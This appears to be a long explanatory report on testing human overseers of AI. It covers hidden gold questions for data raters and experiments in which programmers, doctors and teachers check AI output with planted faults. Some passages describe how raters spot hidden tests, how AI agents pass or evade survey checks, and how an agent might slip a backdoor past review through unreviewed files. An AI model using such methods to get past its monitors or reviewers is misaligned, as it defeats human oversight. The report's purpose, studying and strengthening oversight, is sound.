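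Checkpoint screening has several steps, and an undercover tester can get through if any one of them fails. Fortune (2015) reports that in one of the 2015 tests, the tester set off a metal detector, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. Someone who knew only that the tester got through might have upgraded the metal detector, even though the pat-down was the step that failed.

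The same arithmetic applies to AI oversight. Suppose an automated monitor flags 40% of the faults planted in an AI agent's work, and the person who reads the flagged cases catches 90% of those. Together they catch 36%. A perfect reader would raise this only to 40%, while a monitor that flagged 60% of the faults would raise it to 54%. A company that tested only its readers would see the 90% and might think its oversight was working well, while one that tested only the whole process would see the 36% and might blame the readers. To avoid both mistakes, a company needs to record whether the monitor or the reader missed each planted fault.

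This also matters for fairness. After the 2015 tests, TSA gave nearly all its screeners an extra eight-hour course, although Roth had also blamed the equipment and the procedures. TSA did revise its procedures, and part of the course covered the equipment's limits. If an engineer approves a faulty change because the company's scanner marked it as safe, retraining the engineer will not fix the scanner.

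A test of the whole process can also find routes that no reviewer covers. Planting a backdoor in code that an engineer is about to read tests only whether that engineer would notice it. An AI agent might be able to put the same backdoor in a configuration file that goes live without review. To find such a gap, the tester has to start where the agent starts and try to get the backdoor into the product by any route the agent could use.

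## Hidden known-answer questions for people who label AI data

People who label data for AI models already routinely answer hidden test questions, called gold questions. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, call them the most common way to check quality in crowdsourcing, where someone, known as the requester, hires many people online for small tasks.

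Raters' mistakes can end up in the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters rank a model's replies, and the developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score any reply. The developer then trains the original model to write replies that score higher. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many of the datasets developers use for this.

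### From answer key to score

The requester first needs answers it can trust. Experts usually write them, which is expensive. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of known-answer ("gold") questions in one job from 4.4% to 12.4% would have added 54% to its cost. In 2011, Oleson and colleagues proposed writing a few gold questions by hand and having software generate many more from them. This can provide more gold questions without raising costs, according to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021).

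Oleson and colleagues also say that a good gold question should have an objective answer, look like the ordinary questions, and not come up repeatedly. Each possible answer should be correct about equally often, so that raters don't come to expect one of them. A requester could meet all these requirements with an enormous set of gold questions, but can rarely afford a set that large.

Next, the requester mixes the gold questions into the work. In a job that Checco and colleagues studied, workers sorted sentences from political texts by policy area. They started with a quiz of ten questions, eight of them gold, and then got pages of ten questions, one of them gold. Anyone who scored below 70% on the gold questions was excluded. One rule of thumb is that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a rater provides, so a rater who provides 400 labels should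 get 20 gold questions.

Suppose a rater sorts 400 comments into "abusive" and "acceptable", and 20 of them, ten of each kind, have known answers. The rater correctly labels seven of those ten abusive comments and nine of the ten acceptable ones. That is three misses, one false alarm and a score of 16 out of 20, or 80%.

This clears a 70% pass mark, but the 95% confidence interval for the rater's true accuracy runs from 56% to 94%. On a 20-question test, a rater whose true accuracy is 60% would pass a quarter of the time, and someone tossing a coin would pass 6% of the time. A rater who is right 80% of the time would fail 9% of the time. The test's even split between abusive and acceptable comments also makes abuse look much more common than it probably is. If 2% of real comments are abusive, then at the same rates the rater would flag 14 abusive comments and 98 acceptable ones in every thousand.

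After scoring the rater, the requester can give feedback, count the rater's labels for less, or remove the rater. Counting labels for less works like this. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. The good rater calls a comment abusive and the other two call it acceptable. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the comment is abusive are

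(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6)² = 4

or four to one, so the good rater outweighs the majority. Statistical models can do this for a whole dataset. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, applied one to crowdsourced labels for the meanings of words. It gave a measure of certainty for every label, and the crowdsourced labels cost less than half as much as those from trained annotators.

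### What developers report

Some recent projects publish detailed rules. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), a paper on image generators that confuse the meanings of ambiguous words, required raters to score 85% on an entrance exam. Each task after the exam had a 10% chance of being a "honeypot", another name for a gold question. The project blocked raters for wrong answers and temporarily blocked those who spent less than a second on an image. Raters could do at most 200 tasks a day, so one who reached the limit would see about 20 honeypots. If a single wrong answer were enough for a block, a rater who is right 95% of the time would have a 64% chance of being blocked by the end of that day.

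Meta's Community Alignment dataset records people's preferences between AI replies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that each rater had a training phase of ten tasks, that 9.4% of these tasks were attention tests, and that raters were removed if they failed two. Raters who did only the required ten tasks would have seen about one test on average, so many of them could not have failed two. The project also checked raters' written reasons for their choices and removed more than 350 people who failed multiple quality or performance checks.

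Other accounts are vaguer. Nvidia hired raters for its preference dataset HelpSteer3 through two labelling firms, Scale AI and Translated. The appendix on human subjects in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) mentions "several measures" to stop raters from using AI models but does not say whether they included hidden tests. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, write that the current system relies on an honour code or cumbersome checks by experts. That claim seems a bit sweeping, given Meta's attention tests.

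Labelling firms have good reason to keep their pass marks and gold rates secret, since publishing them would help raters cheat. But a developer that doesn't know these details has to either trust what the firm says about how good its raters are or test them itself. The project behind *MENLO* (2025), which had people rate AI replies in 47 languages, compared outside firms' labels with experts' gold labels and produced a quality report on each firm.

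### How raters spot the gold

Because gold questions are expensive, requesters reuse them, and the repetition can reveal them even when they look identical to the rest. Checco and colleagues analysed the records of a job with 13,371 different questions, 4.3% of them gold. Each ordinary question received five answers, and the totals imply that each gold question received about 21. Workers who pooled the questions they had seen could therefore identify the gold ones by how often they appeared.

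Checco and colleagues designed a browser plug-in that helps workers spot gold questions. It turns each question on a worker's screen into a short code and sends the code to a shared server. Similar questions get similar codes, so software-generated gold questions can still be detected if they differ only slightly from one another. The server counts how often each question has come up and shows the worker how likely it is to be gold.

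In simulations based on that job's records, workers who used the plug-in could skip half the questions and still stay above the 70% pass mark. In some versions of another job, they could skip four out of five. The simulations assume that every worker uses the plug-in. If only one in ten did, they would save hardly any time. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* may have been open to the same attack. Its gold images made up about 2% of the dataset but 10% of the tasks, so each would have come up about five times as often as an ordinary image.

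Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. Checco and colleagues recruited 244 people to sort customer reviews of shoes and clothes, and some of them had a plug-in that correctly marked every gold question. These workers spent longer on the marked questions, but their average accuracy on each page rose from 79% to 87%. After the first three pages, they got 92% of the unmarked questions right, compared with 64% for workers without the plug-in.

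That improvement seems overstated. Workers in a pilot got about 90% of the ordinary questions right without the plug-in, so the comparison group probably did unusually badly. The requester also supplied the plug-in, which may have made workers more careful. Still, there is no sign that knowing which questions were tests led workers to neglect the others.

Telling workers about the gold questions can even improve their labels. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports that workers who drew boxes around objects in images were 7% more accurate with openly declared gold questions. A requester who cares more about better labels than about an unbiased measure of the workers may not need to hide the gold questions.

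### When an AI model does the rating

A rater who pastes every question into a chatbot may pass all the gold questions, but the score then measures the chatbot's accuracy. This matters a great deal if the requester wants to know what people think, or wants people to check a model's work independently, though it may not matter if the requester only wants correct answers.

Estimates of how often online workers use AI to do their tasks vary widely. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding that as many as 40% of workers used AI to summarise texts. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) measured AI use directly, from the chat histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users who also took part in studies on Prolific, a platform that recruits people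 for research. About two thirds had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but they had used it for only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

Both figures could be right, since summarising a text is an obvious job for a chatbot and most Prolific studies ask for something else. But 1% may be too low for AI labelling. Sehgal and colleagues could detect only ChatGPT use, and about three quarters of the workers also used another AI service. Workers were also more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid submissions, which suggests that use may be higher in skilled labelling work.

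Requesters paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions explicitly banned AI and the requester had made a payment decision. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the form most labels take, but Prolific's AI detector covers only open-ended text.

Free text gives requesters more signs that a worker used AI, but the signs are ambiguous. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, mostly from the style or from how fast they arrived. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI on the survey itself. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste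 on a page with an open question, though people also copy text for innocent reasons.

An AI agent can also do the whole job without a person. Ordinary attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, do little to stop it. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that passed 99.8% of its checks in 6,000 trials. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that such warnings overstate the danger. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their objection has some merit, because an agent's ability to pass checks doesn't show how many agents are in use.

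Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to estimate how many online survey respondents are AI agents. They gave 12 tests to AI agents and to 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that people nearly always passed and agents often failed. The best one was based on how respondents typed. The ordinary attention check was not among the five. The share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person.

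One agent, whose designer knew all the tests, escaped detection every time. It cost $6.23 to run per survey, while people earned $1 for taking the survey. That cost would deter people from using it on low-paying surveys, but not on expert labelling, where a task can pay much more. But Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran some agents on a single powerful PC for the price of the electricity. No single check reliably caught all nine agents they tested.

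Some developers use blind tests to check whether labelers do the work themselves, rather than how well they do it. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes paying people to choose the better of two AI-written research plans and catching one of them using an AI model in a pilot. The researchers then hid instructions in white text in the task document. A person would not see them, but anyone who copied the whole task into a chatbot would copy them too.

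How well such traps work depends heavily on how the instruction is hidden. In the tests by Rilla and colleagues, instructions in nearly white text caught an agent in only one of 360 runs, while an instruction hidden in a different part of the page's code caught five of the nine agents every time. Those agents read the web page by themselves, so white text may work better against a person who copies and pastes.

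Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest a method for multiple-choice labels that needs neither an answer key nor a trap. The requester asks an AI model the same questions and looks for what raters add to its answers. Suppose the model calls 100 comments abusive, and careful raters all consider the same 20 of them acceptable. Two careful raters will agree on every comment. If the requester compares one rater's answer on one comment with the other's answer on a different comment, the answers will match by chance 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The rater's score is the difference between 100% and 68%, or 32 points.

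Now suppose a rater copies the model and calls all 100 comments abusive. This rater agrees with a careful one on 80% of the comments, but their answers also match 80% of the time when they are about different comments, so the score is zero. The method worked in simulations based on two real datasets, in which raters sometimes copied the model or guessed. It can fail if the rater uses a different model from the requester's, or reads the comments and mixes in the model's answers in a cleverer way.

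Some requesters allow AI help. For the preference dataset in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an AI model first judged replies to objective questions, and raters then read the replies after seeing its verdict. This speeds up the work, but the model's verdict may influence the rater. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 raters labelled subjective material, some of them after seeing an AI model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make these raters faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's.

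When the researchers then scored AI models against the labels influenced by the suggestions, the models looked much better. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both misses and false alarms, rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels. As with the software that marks mammograms, a test of the rater therefore has to include questions that the AI gets wrong.

### Preferences with no right answer

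Whether a preference can have an answer key depends on what the developer wants from the rater. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities, which it calls extension, evidence and authority.

 

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes three roles that raters can play. If they extend the developer's judgement, the right answer is whatever the developer would have said, so the developer can write the answer key. If their labels are evidence about something, such as whether most users would find a reply insulting, a right answer exists, but finding it may take a survey. If they have the authority to decide, perhaps as representatives of the public, no one can use an answer key to overrule them, and a hidden test can check only whether they were paying attention.

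Even careful people often disagree. Anthropic once measured 63% agreement in its own preference labelling, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), while random choices between two options would agree 50% of the time. So a rater who disagrees with an expert may be careless or just have different tastes.

Liu, Wang and colleagues work out how much harder this makes the test. Suppose a rater judges a share η of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. The chance of agreeing with an expert is then

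½ + ½ηc

where c is 0 if careful raters agree with the expert only as often as chance would produce, and 1 if they always agree. Agreement of 63% corresponds to c = 0.26.

The alternative they propose is to show the rater some pairs twice and check whether the answers match. The formula is the same, except that c now measures how consistent a careful rater is. If careful raters contradict themselves 5% of the time, c is 0.9. A third option is to use gold pairs in which one reply is so much worse that careful raters choose correctly 99% of the time, which makes c 0.98.

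The table compares a rater who is careful on 95% of pairs with one who is careful on 80%. The last column gives roughly how many test pairs it takes to tell them apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

| What the tester compares the answer with | Matches, careful on 95% | Matches, careful on 80% | Test pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert's preference | 62% | 60% | 6,700 |
| The rater's own earlier answer | 93% | 86% | 220 |
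| A gold pair with one much worse reply | 97% | 89% | 120 |

A tester who knew how the whole population would split on each pair could do better than the result in the first row. Even then, Liu, Wang and colleagues find that checking one rater takes 100 to 500 pairs on three of the four real datasets they examined. They point out that a company that has that much expert time available could have the experts do the rating.

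Gold pairs in which one reply is much worse are the most efficient, but someone has to find them. Liu, Cai and colleagues use a reward model to select the pairs on which its confidence is highest, and suggest that experts then remove the bad ones. They tested 90 raters with such pairs and with obvious checks such as "please select the first option". Raters who passed the realistic gold pairs did better on the rest of the work than raters who failed them, and this gap was larger than the one for the obvious checks.

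However, these pairs are a poor test of judgement on close calls, which is often what the developer is paying for. They are also the easiest pairs for an AI model, so a rater who passes the work to a chatbot should do very well on them.

Showing raters the same pair of replies twice requires no answer key and allows for unusual tastes. But it catches little besides random answering. A rater who always picks the longer reply is perfectly consistent, as is one who remembers their first answer, and an AI model answering in a rater's place may be fairly consistent too.

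Expert consensus suits cases where the developer has written detailed guidelines and wants to know whether raters follow them. It cannot show that the experts' preferences are better than the rater's. Asking several experts and keeping only the pairs they agree on makes the key more reliable, but it also removes the contested cases. Similarly, raters in *Skywork-Reward-V2* prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. This probably made the dataset cleaner, but a model trained on it would learn less about the questions that divide people.

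*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) kept some contested cases by combining known-answer questions with multiple judgments of each text. Raters judged whether texts in their own language were inappropriate. Each set of 50 texts included 10 that were almost certainly inappropriate, and raters had to mark more than 95% of these correctly. Two people judged every text, and a third settled disagreements.

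All ten known texts had the same answer, however, so a rater who marked everything inappropriate would have passed. Frequent disagreement with the second rater would have exposed this, but a few clearly acceptable texts would have caught it directly.

### When the answer key is wrong

Answer keys contain mistakes too. If one gold answer in 20 is wrong, a perfect rater will score 95%, while a rater who shares the key's mistakes will score 100%. This does little harm when the pass mark is 70%, but a rule that blocked people after one wrong answer would block the perfect rater at the first question with a wrong gold answer.

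Gold questions chosen with a reward model are quite likely to contain such mistakes unless people check them. Liu, Cai and colleagues found that, for most of the datasets they tried, their reward model matched human preferences on more than 90% of the pairs where its confidence was highest. That could still leave several disputed answers in every hundred, so they recommend having experts filter the pairs.

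Raters' answers can help find the bad questions. If 40 of 50 raters who do well on the other gold questions give the same "wrong" answer to one question, either the key is wrong or the question is unusually deceptive. Google's *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units*, a patent application, describes using workers' responses and accuracy to choose gold questions, then removing questions that turn out to be too old or too subjective.

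Dropping questions that most raters fail is sensible maintenance, but if the requester drops all of them, the test will gradually come to measure conformity, much as the firearms test did when it accepted the most common answer. A deceptive question with a provable answer is one of the most useful a tester can have, because it shows what competent people tend to miss. Someone therefore has to go back to the evidence and decide whether the raters or the answer key was right.

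Raters could help find mistakes in the gold answers if they had a way to object. The raters in *MENLO* had a log for raising difficult cases and questions about the guidelines. But a rater can dispute a gold answer only after learning that their own answer was marked wrong, which reveals that the question was a test. A requester who wants to hear objections therefore has to either keep replacing the gold questions or wait until the job ends to show raters what they got wrong.

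## Experiments with planted errors in AI output

A rater can answer a gold question in seconds, but an overseer may need ten minutes to check a finished piece of AI work. Researchers test this slower checking by giving people AI work with known faults and counting how many they catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) did this with programmers, who let through more faults than they fixed and usually felt confident about the code they handed in.

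### Thirty-six programmers and an AI coding agent

The 36 programmers were between 19 and 35 years old and knew at least basic Python. Each had to produce six small functions that a gym might need, such as one that calculates members' bills. An AI agent wrote the code. The programmer could read the code, edit it, run it on examples or question the agent about it, but could hand it in only after it had passed automatic checks.

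Dissanayake and colleagues controlled what the agent wrote. In each of two rounds, every programmer got one correct function, one with a fault that made the checks fail, and one with a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. The instructions don't seem to have mentioned planted faults. After the first round, the programmers saw how their three solutions had actually performed.

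The programmers resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. (One of the 72 tasks had no usable result.) In 65 of the 71 tasks, the programmer did something beyond running the required checks, so the failures rarely came from not checking. The 43 failures break down as follows.

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
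| Tested for a plausible problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Ran a test that exposed the defect and did not notice | 5 |
| Noticed the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

The billing function shows why general checks were not enough. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. To find the error, a programmer had to read the code closely or think of testing a charge together with an equal refund, which should total zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal it.

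The four cases in the last row of the table aren't really failures of oversight, because someone whose job is only to approve or reject the code would have rejected it. With those four included, the programmers found 32 of the 71 defects, or 45%.

### How far 71 tasks go

If the tasks were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share resolved would run from 28% to 52%. That range is narrow enough to show that these programmers often let silent defects through. But the tasks used only six different defects, and the result depends heavily on which six were chosen. Excluding the easiest defect lowers the share resolved to 32%, and excluding the hardest raises it to 46%.

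The programmers resolved 18 of 35 defects in the second round, compared with 10 of 36 in the first. The improvement remains statistically significant after adjusting for task order. They ran extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but in the second their checks were better targeted and they were more likely to understand the results. One explained that failing a task had made them think there "might be a trap in the questions". The second round was therefore closer to a declared test than the first. Practice may also have helped, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of suspicion.

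A more striking result rests on much less data. When a silent defect came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, programmers resolved 12 of 24 such defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. (Based on the paper's other totals, the 12 should be 13, which makes little difference.) If the difference holds up, it would suggest that a visible failure makes people alert and that a single good result relaxes them again.

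The 1 in 11 figure comes from six people, and its confidence interval runs from nearly 0% to 41%. If those six had resolved one more defect in total, the difference would no longer be significant on a standard test. Over all the tasks, programmers did no better after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%), so the effect appears only when the later tasks are split into two groups. The effect would also be surprisingly short-lived compared with the one in simulated baggage searches, where bursts of targets helped people for a few dozen cases. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, which seems right. It is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but not to redesign a company's review process.

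More skilled programmers resolved more of their silent defects. The six beginners resolved 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. These groups are small too, but the pattern is expected, so it needs less evidence. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Confidence that does not track accuracy

After each task, the programmers rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where a silent defect remained. Their average confidence was only slightly lower when they failed than when they succeeded, and it hardly changed after they learned their first-round results.

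Confidence is therefore a poor way to decide which approvals to recheck. A company that rechecked every approval rated 3 or less would have caught nine of the 43 faulty functions and shipped the rest.

Two other measures looked more promising. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. The 16 people who resolved one defect and failed on the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they resolved. But programmers who find a defect then have to spend time fixing it and testing the result, and finding it also gives them a reason to feel thorough. So it's hard to say how much of either difference existed before they found anything, which is when an employer would need to know.

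More checking can make people more confident in a wrong answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) hired 106 freelancers to judge answers from GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, to 48 difficult two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and the invented language Lojban. The model made the errors itself, and experts had established the right answers. The freelancers were told that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions. They then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online without AI. Half also got research suggestions written by the model.

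The freelancers were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them. They would have scored 75% if they had accepted every answer. On average, they were more confident in the model's answer after doing their research than before, including when it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Several freelancers explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had taken this as support. However, some increase in confidence is reasonable in that situation. Suppose that 20 minutes of research exposes a wrong answer one time in five and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% confident and finds nothing wrong should then be

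0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 79%

confident. This applies even on the questions where the AI happens to be wrong, because the researcher cannot tell which those are. So a rise in confidence doesn't prove bias by itself. The more worrying result is that hours of research left the freelancers no more accurate than someone who did none and always agreed with the AI. They were in much the same position as the programmers who reran the supplied example, since most of what they looked at could not have shown them the error.

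A person working with an AI can also score well while checking little of its output. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered factual questions better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that people did best on the questions they answered without consulting the model. This suggests that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

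Suppose a person knows a fifth of the answers for certain and accepts the model's answer on everything else, where it is right 75% of the time. Together they score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%. This beats the model alone, even though the person caught no errors on unfamiliar questions. The advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. A tester who wants to measure oversight of more capable AI should therefore report the errors caught on questions the person could not have answered alone.

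One remedy, having people first read the model's arguments for both answers, had mixed results. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, the model alone was right 75% of the time, people who talked to it were right 69% of the time, and those who first read the arguments were right 73% of the time. The earlier version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that the arguments helped when the model was wrong, but neither group beat the model overall.

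### The errors people catch

An average catch rate hides large differences between errors. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, each silent defect went to about 12 programmers.

| What the faulty code did | Resolved | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Treated back-to-back classes as overlapping | 1 of 12 | 4.1 |
| Dropped members who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.1 |
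| Kept a machine's first status reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 |
| Kept the first waiting-list request in the file, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.3 |
| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different labels | 6 of 12 | 3.8 |
| Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.5 |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is too large to be due to chance, even with 12 people in each. An employer could not have told from the programmers' confidence which of these faults they were missing.

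*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured this much more precisely by testing 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the worker had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that a language model had made on the same task. A tutorial explained the rules and gave examples. Only the last seven tables counted towards the score, and four of those had wrong figures.

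Workers caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke a rule about what to count. Not knowing the rules caused false alarms as well as misses. Only 21% of workers accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

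These workers' catch rate depends on the mix of planted errors. They would catch 77% if there were nine wrong-digit errors for every broken rule, but only 36% if the proportions were reversed. Because a catch rate means very little without this information, a company that reports one for its reviewers should also report the mix of errors it planted.

The workers' overall accuracy was about 67%, only about 10 points above the 57% they would have scored by calling every figure wrong. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth made no real difference. The bonus may have been too small, or most people may have already been trying but not understood the rules well enough.

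Beck and colleagues also required half of the workers to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Beck and colleagues present this as a harm in their abstract, but accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it. Both descriptions are fair because the extra work mainly made workers more reluctant to reject figures. In most review tools, rejecting something already takes more work than approving it, so a company that cares more about misses than false alarms should probably make rejecting easier.

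### Which way people lean

Automation bias is easy to see in experiments where the AI is wrong, but harder to measure fairly. Even someone who gives advice exactly the weight it deserves will sometimes do worse when the advice is bad.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial that has this problem. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

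Doctors offered the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the errors did not lower scores on the other three, the drop on the three with errors was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, around 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the drop on those cases among doctors who did may have been nearer 40 points.

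This shows that wrong advice misled trained doctors. It doesn't show how much they over-trusted ChatGPT, because the right level of trust depends on how often its advice is normally right. The study also had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether the doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, suggests that a warning helps. In it, 72 doctors received recommendations from a newer ChatGPT model, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. The benefit presumably depends on the lights being right, and doctors might check green-light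 cases less carefully than they would with no lights.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

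Yet Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. The two results are compatible because a radiologist can trust the AI less than its accuracy warrants and still trust it enough to accept a mistake. A test that plants only errors can't detect too little trust, so testers also need cases where the AI is right and the reviewer is tempted to disagree.

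The trial in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by keeping the error the same and changing only its supposed source. The researchers asked 1,339 Greek teachers to mark one piece of student work in their own subject. A checklist showed which of the answer's five parts were right, so the fair mark was easy to work out. The teachers also saw a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, said to come from either a colleague or an AI system. The suggestion was always wrong, because about half of the teachers were marking work that deserved an 8 and the others were marking work that deserved a 2.

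When the suggested mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI. The gap was 14% larger with the AI label, or 22% in the published figure, which adjusts for differences between the teachers. Either way, the difference is two or three tenths of a point. It seems more striking that around half of the three-point error remained in both groups, although the teachers had the checklist in front of them.

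When the suggested mark was too generous, it made no significant difference whether it was labelled as a colleague's or an AI's. But teachers corrected generous marks less fully than harsh ones, leaving gaps of 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, perhaps because they were reluctant to give a student 2 out of 10. The direction of the error mattered more than the AI label, and an employer who tested only harsh marks would have missed this.

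Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the teachers rated the AI as less competent, fair and accountable than a colleague, yet deferred to it more when it was harsh. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI look capable. That is possible, but it does not fit well with the low ratings. The teachers gave those ratings after marking, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. Deference also looked stronger among younger and more technologically confident teachers, but Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the confidence intervals overlap.

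In the emissions experiment, some of the workers had answered questions about AI a week earlier. Those who disliked it caught more errors and were more accurate overall. This is weak evidence for hiring sceptics as overseers, because most of the scored figures were wrong, which favours anyone who tends to object.

Suppose, for illustration, that a sceptic catches 70% of errors and raises false alarms on 35% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60% and raises false alarms on 25%. If four in seven figures are wrong, as in the experiment, the sceptic judges 68% of figures correctly and the enthusiast 66%. If one in a hundred is wrong, the sceptic judges 65% correctly and the enthusiast 75%. The sceptic's greater accuracy in the experiment would not carry over to work with so few errors, though the sceptic would still miss fewer of them, which may be what the employer wants.

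### Would overseers at work do better or worse?

In all of these experiments, errors were far more common than they would be in most real work.

| Experiment | Share of cases with an error | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 2 in 3, half of them visible | Passing the checks did not guarantee correct code |
| Beck and colleagues | 4 in 7 | The rules, with examples |
| Recchia and colleagues | 1 in 4 | The AI was right most of the time |
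| Goulas and colleagues | All | Which parts of the student's answer were right |
| Doctors in Pakistan | 1 in 2, for half of the doctors | How to evaluate AI output critically |
| Radiologists with a simulated AI | 12 in 40, after ten correct cases | The suggestions came from a new AI product |

The experiments probably underestimate how often overseers miss errors, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as the radiologists did in the breast-screening clinic. An overseer who has approved two hundred sound changes in a row also has much more reason to trust the AI than someone on their third task. But the experiments probably overestimate how often overseers raise false alarms, because people object more readily when they have already seen several errors.

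Whether early experience has a lasting effect is less clear. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures all correct for some workers and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how the workers judged the remaining seven. Three figures may be too few to show an effect, and real overseers often use the same system for months.

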